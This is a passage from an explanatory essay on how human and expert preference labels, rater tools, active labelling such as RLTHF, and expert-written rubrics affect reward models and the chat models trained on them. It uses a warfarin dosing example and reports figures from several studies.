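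| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

Adding the specialists' labels to the general ones raised the scores by 2.8 and 4.0 points, but those labels also increased the data by 74% and covered new kinds of prompts, so the gain may not be due to expertise. The science labels are more suggestive because they produced about the same scores as the general labels from roughly a quarter as many pairs. Here too, though, the prompts differed as well as the raters. To isolate the raters' contribution, the general raters would have had to label the science questions too.

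The code results show how an expert label can be right and still lower a benchmark score. The model trained only on software engineers' labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, while the model trained on general labels scored 59.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that they had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark counts only whether the code works. Professional programmers value readable code because somebody has to maintain it.

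The researchers then used three reward models to train the same chat model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the ranking of the reward models changed completely. The results below are from Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with a language model judging the answers. The chat model scored 62.4 before this training.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Chat model's score on Arena Hard |
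|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| General, science and code | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| An older reward model from NVIDIA | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the worst of the three chat models, while the older reward model, which came last on both benchmarks, produced a much better one. Both the specialists' labels and the way the reward models treat length may have contributed to the score of 87.0. When the researchers made a wrong answer longer, the model trained on general, science and code labels preferred the short correct answer 59.8% of the time, down from 84.6% when both were short. For the model trained on other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. If the judge on Arena Hard also favors long answers, as language models often do, it would score a chat model higher for writing them. No users or specialists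 judged the chat models' answers in this comparison, so we don't know whether the training pleased either group.

### Search engines and AI tools

Giving the same people better tools can improve their judgement, as can hiring people with qualifications. Liu and colleagues tested the use of better tools while building a collection of 40 million preference pairs from public sources. They started with a reward model trained on a small, clean dataset and added pairs filtered in different ways. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

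The researchers then studied what made the human labels useful by having the same raters label three comparable sets of pairs with increasing amounts of help.

| What the raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | — |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
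| Also search engines, AI assistants and detailed rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Access to tools, together with the rules for using them, accounts for 2.1 of the 3.2 points. Raters had to use a search engine when a question needed fact-checking, and had to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in doubt. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the decision themselves.

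This is evidence for assisted judgement rather than credentials, because the same people, with the same degrees, did all three tasks. Their unaided labels produced a gain of only 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point difference that already existed between the three sets of pairs. If the raters did the unaided set first, practice may explain part of the later improvement, but probably not most of it.

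The gain from tools also doesn't seem to come from raters copying the AI. If they had passed on a chatbot's opinion, their labels should have added about as much as the language models' own, which added only 0.1 points. More likely, the tools helped raters find errors. Several benchmarks test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, where a search or a test run can settle which answer is right. The result therefore supports buying tools for questions like the warfarin dose, but it is little evidence about whether they help with stories.

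Liu and colleagues didn't compare raters with different qualifications, so expertise may also matter. A physician with a search engine may well judge a drug interaction better than a crowd worker with one, for instance by knowing what to search for. But a study that compares unaided crowd workers with experts who look things up can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of looking things up. The graduate students' check of Chatbot Arena's votes has the same problem.

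### What this implies for reflective labels

Harsanyi's idea of reflection included looking up facts before choosing, so the experiment with tools is also indirect evidence for reflective labels. A rater who switches answers after looking up a dose has the same aim but more information, as Ron would if he learned the medical facts.

The experiment doesn't test the other kinds of reflection, because raters weren't asked to reconsider an initial choice and saw no arguments from people who disagreed. If each rater had recorded a choice before and after using the tools, Liu and colleagues could have trained one reward model on the first choices and another on the revised ones, with the same pairs, raters and number of labels.

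The studies that did prompt people to reflect on their values provide less evidence about reward models. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on their graph of values. Blair and colleagues tested their predictions on labels that the same participants gave after the same conversations, which strongly favoured their method. For a fairer test, researchers could train one agent on a reward learned with the conversations and another on a reward learned without them, then show the participants both agents' behaviour some weeks later and ask which they prefer.

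### Sending experts the hard cases

If expert labels are valuable but expensive, a developer might use them only where they change the result. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to find those cases:

1. A language model labels every pair, using a short description of what makes a good answer.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels, then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
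3. Where they agree strongly, the AI's label stays. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the developer reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs from the doubtful region next to these.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each of which counts four times, and on the AI labels that look safest. The process then repeats.

Xu and colleagues report that having people label only 6% of Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 pairs, or about 9,700 pairs, raised the reward model's accuracy to 89.6%, from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone. On a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, labelling 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly.

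A language model trained on the resulting labels also benefited. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, it beat its starting version 58.1% of the time on Anthropic's dataset, compared with 55.7% for a model trained only on human labels, 52.5% for one trained with randomly placed human labels, and 49.2% for one trained only on AI labels.

Xu and colleagues present the method as a way to use scarce specialists, for example when only a company's own staff may read its data. However, they tested it on existing public labels, not on labels from specialists. Because those labels contain many mistakes, they first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20% of those in the summary dataset. They then treated the resulting labels as correct, both when simulating human raters and when measuring accuracy.

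This makes the task easier than real expert labelling would be, and the reported 89.6% is partly agreement with another reward model. An expert is most useful when right about something that most raters missed, but a reward model trained on everyone's labels would give the expert's label a low probability, and the correction step would reverse it. Xu and colleagues defend the step by showing that a model trained on the corrected labels won more often (55.7% against 51.0%), but the judge was again a language model.

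The method can also miss dangerous medical errors. If GPT-4o favours a well-formatted answer with the wrong dose, and the reward model has learned to reward good formatting, both will confidently choose the wrong answer and the pair will never reach a physician. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the confident labels, fewer than 0.1% of the data, to see whether the AI has misunderstood the task. A developer who wants experts to catch errors that machines and lay raters share would need them to check a much larger random sample of the confident cases, at least on topics where a mistake could hurt someone.

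### Experts' criteria in place of their choices

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain and leave the scoring to a language model. A list of such criteria, with points attached, is a rubric. HealthBench, a test of chat models' health answers that OpenAI released in 2025, works this way: physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets. In the earlier warfarin question, a doctor's rubric might look like this:

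| Criterion | Points | Plain answer | Technical answer | Friendly but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to take two tablets | +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Says to take the next tablet at the usual time | +5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Says to record the missed dose for the clinic | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tells the patient to take two tablets | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Uses medical terms without explaining them | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
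| **Total** | | 18 | 8 | −7 |

A preference label would record only that the doctor chose the plain answer over the technical one. The rubric also shows why, and it gives a wrong answer a low score even if the alternative is worse. One rubric can score every answer a chat model gives to the same prompt during training, whereas a preference label covers two answers. However, the criteria for the warfarin question can't score an answer about insulin, while a reward model can generalise across questions.

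Gehrmann reports that Google used rubrics alongside learned reward models to train Gemini 2.5, and warns that rubrics work only if everyone defines the criteria in the same way. Even "hallucination" has many definitions. Experts may also agree on which passages are faulty but not on how to judge the whole text. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) turned 19 experts' definitions of slop into a list of faults. Using this list, three professional copy-editors often marked the same passages but barely agreed on which texts were slop overall (kappas from −0.12 to 0.11).

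Rubrics also depend on experts knowing what they look for. Lin and colleagues' study suggests that they don't always know, since the experts' stated criteria mostly made a model worse at predicting their scores. A language model might instead work out the criteria from what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring for children in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. An earlier project had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 short tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a set of steps.

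GPT-4o then wrote replies to new mistakes, using one guide or the other, and scored them from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies written with the extracted steps scored 0.25 points higher on average than those written with the tutors' own guide. The advantage was 0.45 for caring, 0.12 for sounding human and 0.17 for usefulness, though the usefulness difference could be due to chance. The extracted steps began with acknowledging the pupil's effort and ended with encouragement, while the tutors' own guide included encouragement as only one option among many.

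The same thing happened when novices, about 90 in each group, wrote replies after reading one of the guides. Those given the extracted steps came 0.52 points closer to the experts' scores than those given the tutors' guide, again because their replies seemed more caring, though not clearly more useful.

There is reason to doubt that GPT-4o had identified what made the tutors skilled. General advice on correcting students, taken from a college web page, produced overall scores as high as the extracted steps did, although the extracted steps did better on usefulness. GPT-4o also scored its own guided replies 0.68 points higher than the expert tutors' replies. Either its replies were better than the tutors', or it favoured its own. Grok gave similar results as the judge, which counts against simple self-preference, but language models may share a bias towards replies that contain praise. Eight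 people with tutoring experience also rated 40 of the replies. Their average scores matched GPT-4o's well for caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54), the quality that matters most for learning.

Cho and colleagues didn't train a reward model, but a developer could use the extracted steps as a rubric. On this evidence, training on it would probably make the chat model a more encouraging tutor. It would be a better tutor only if pupils went on to correct their mistakes, which the study didn't measure.
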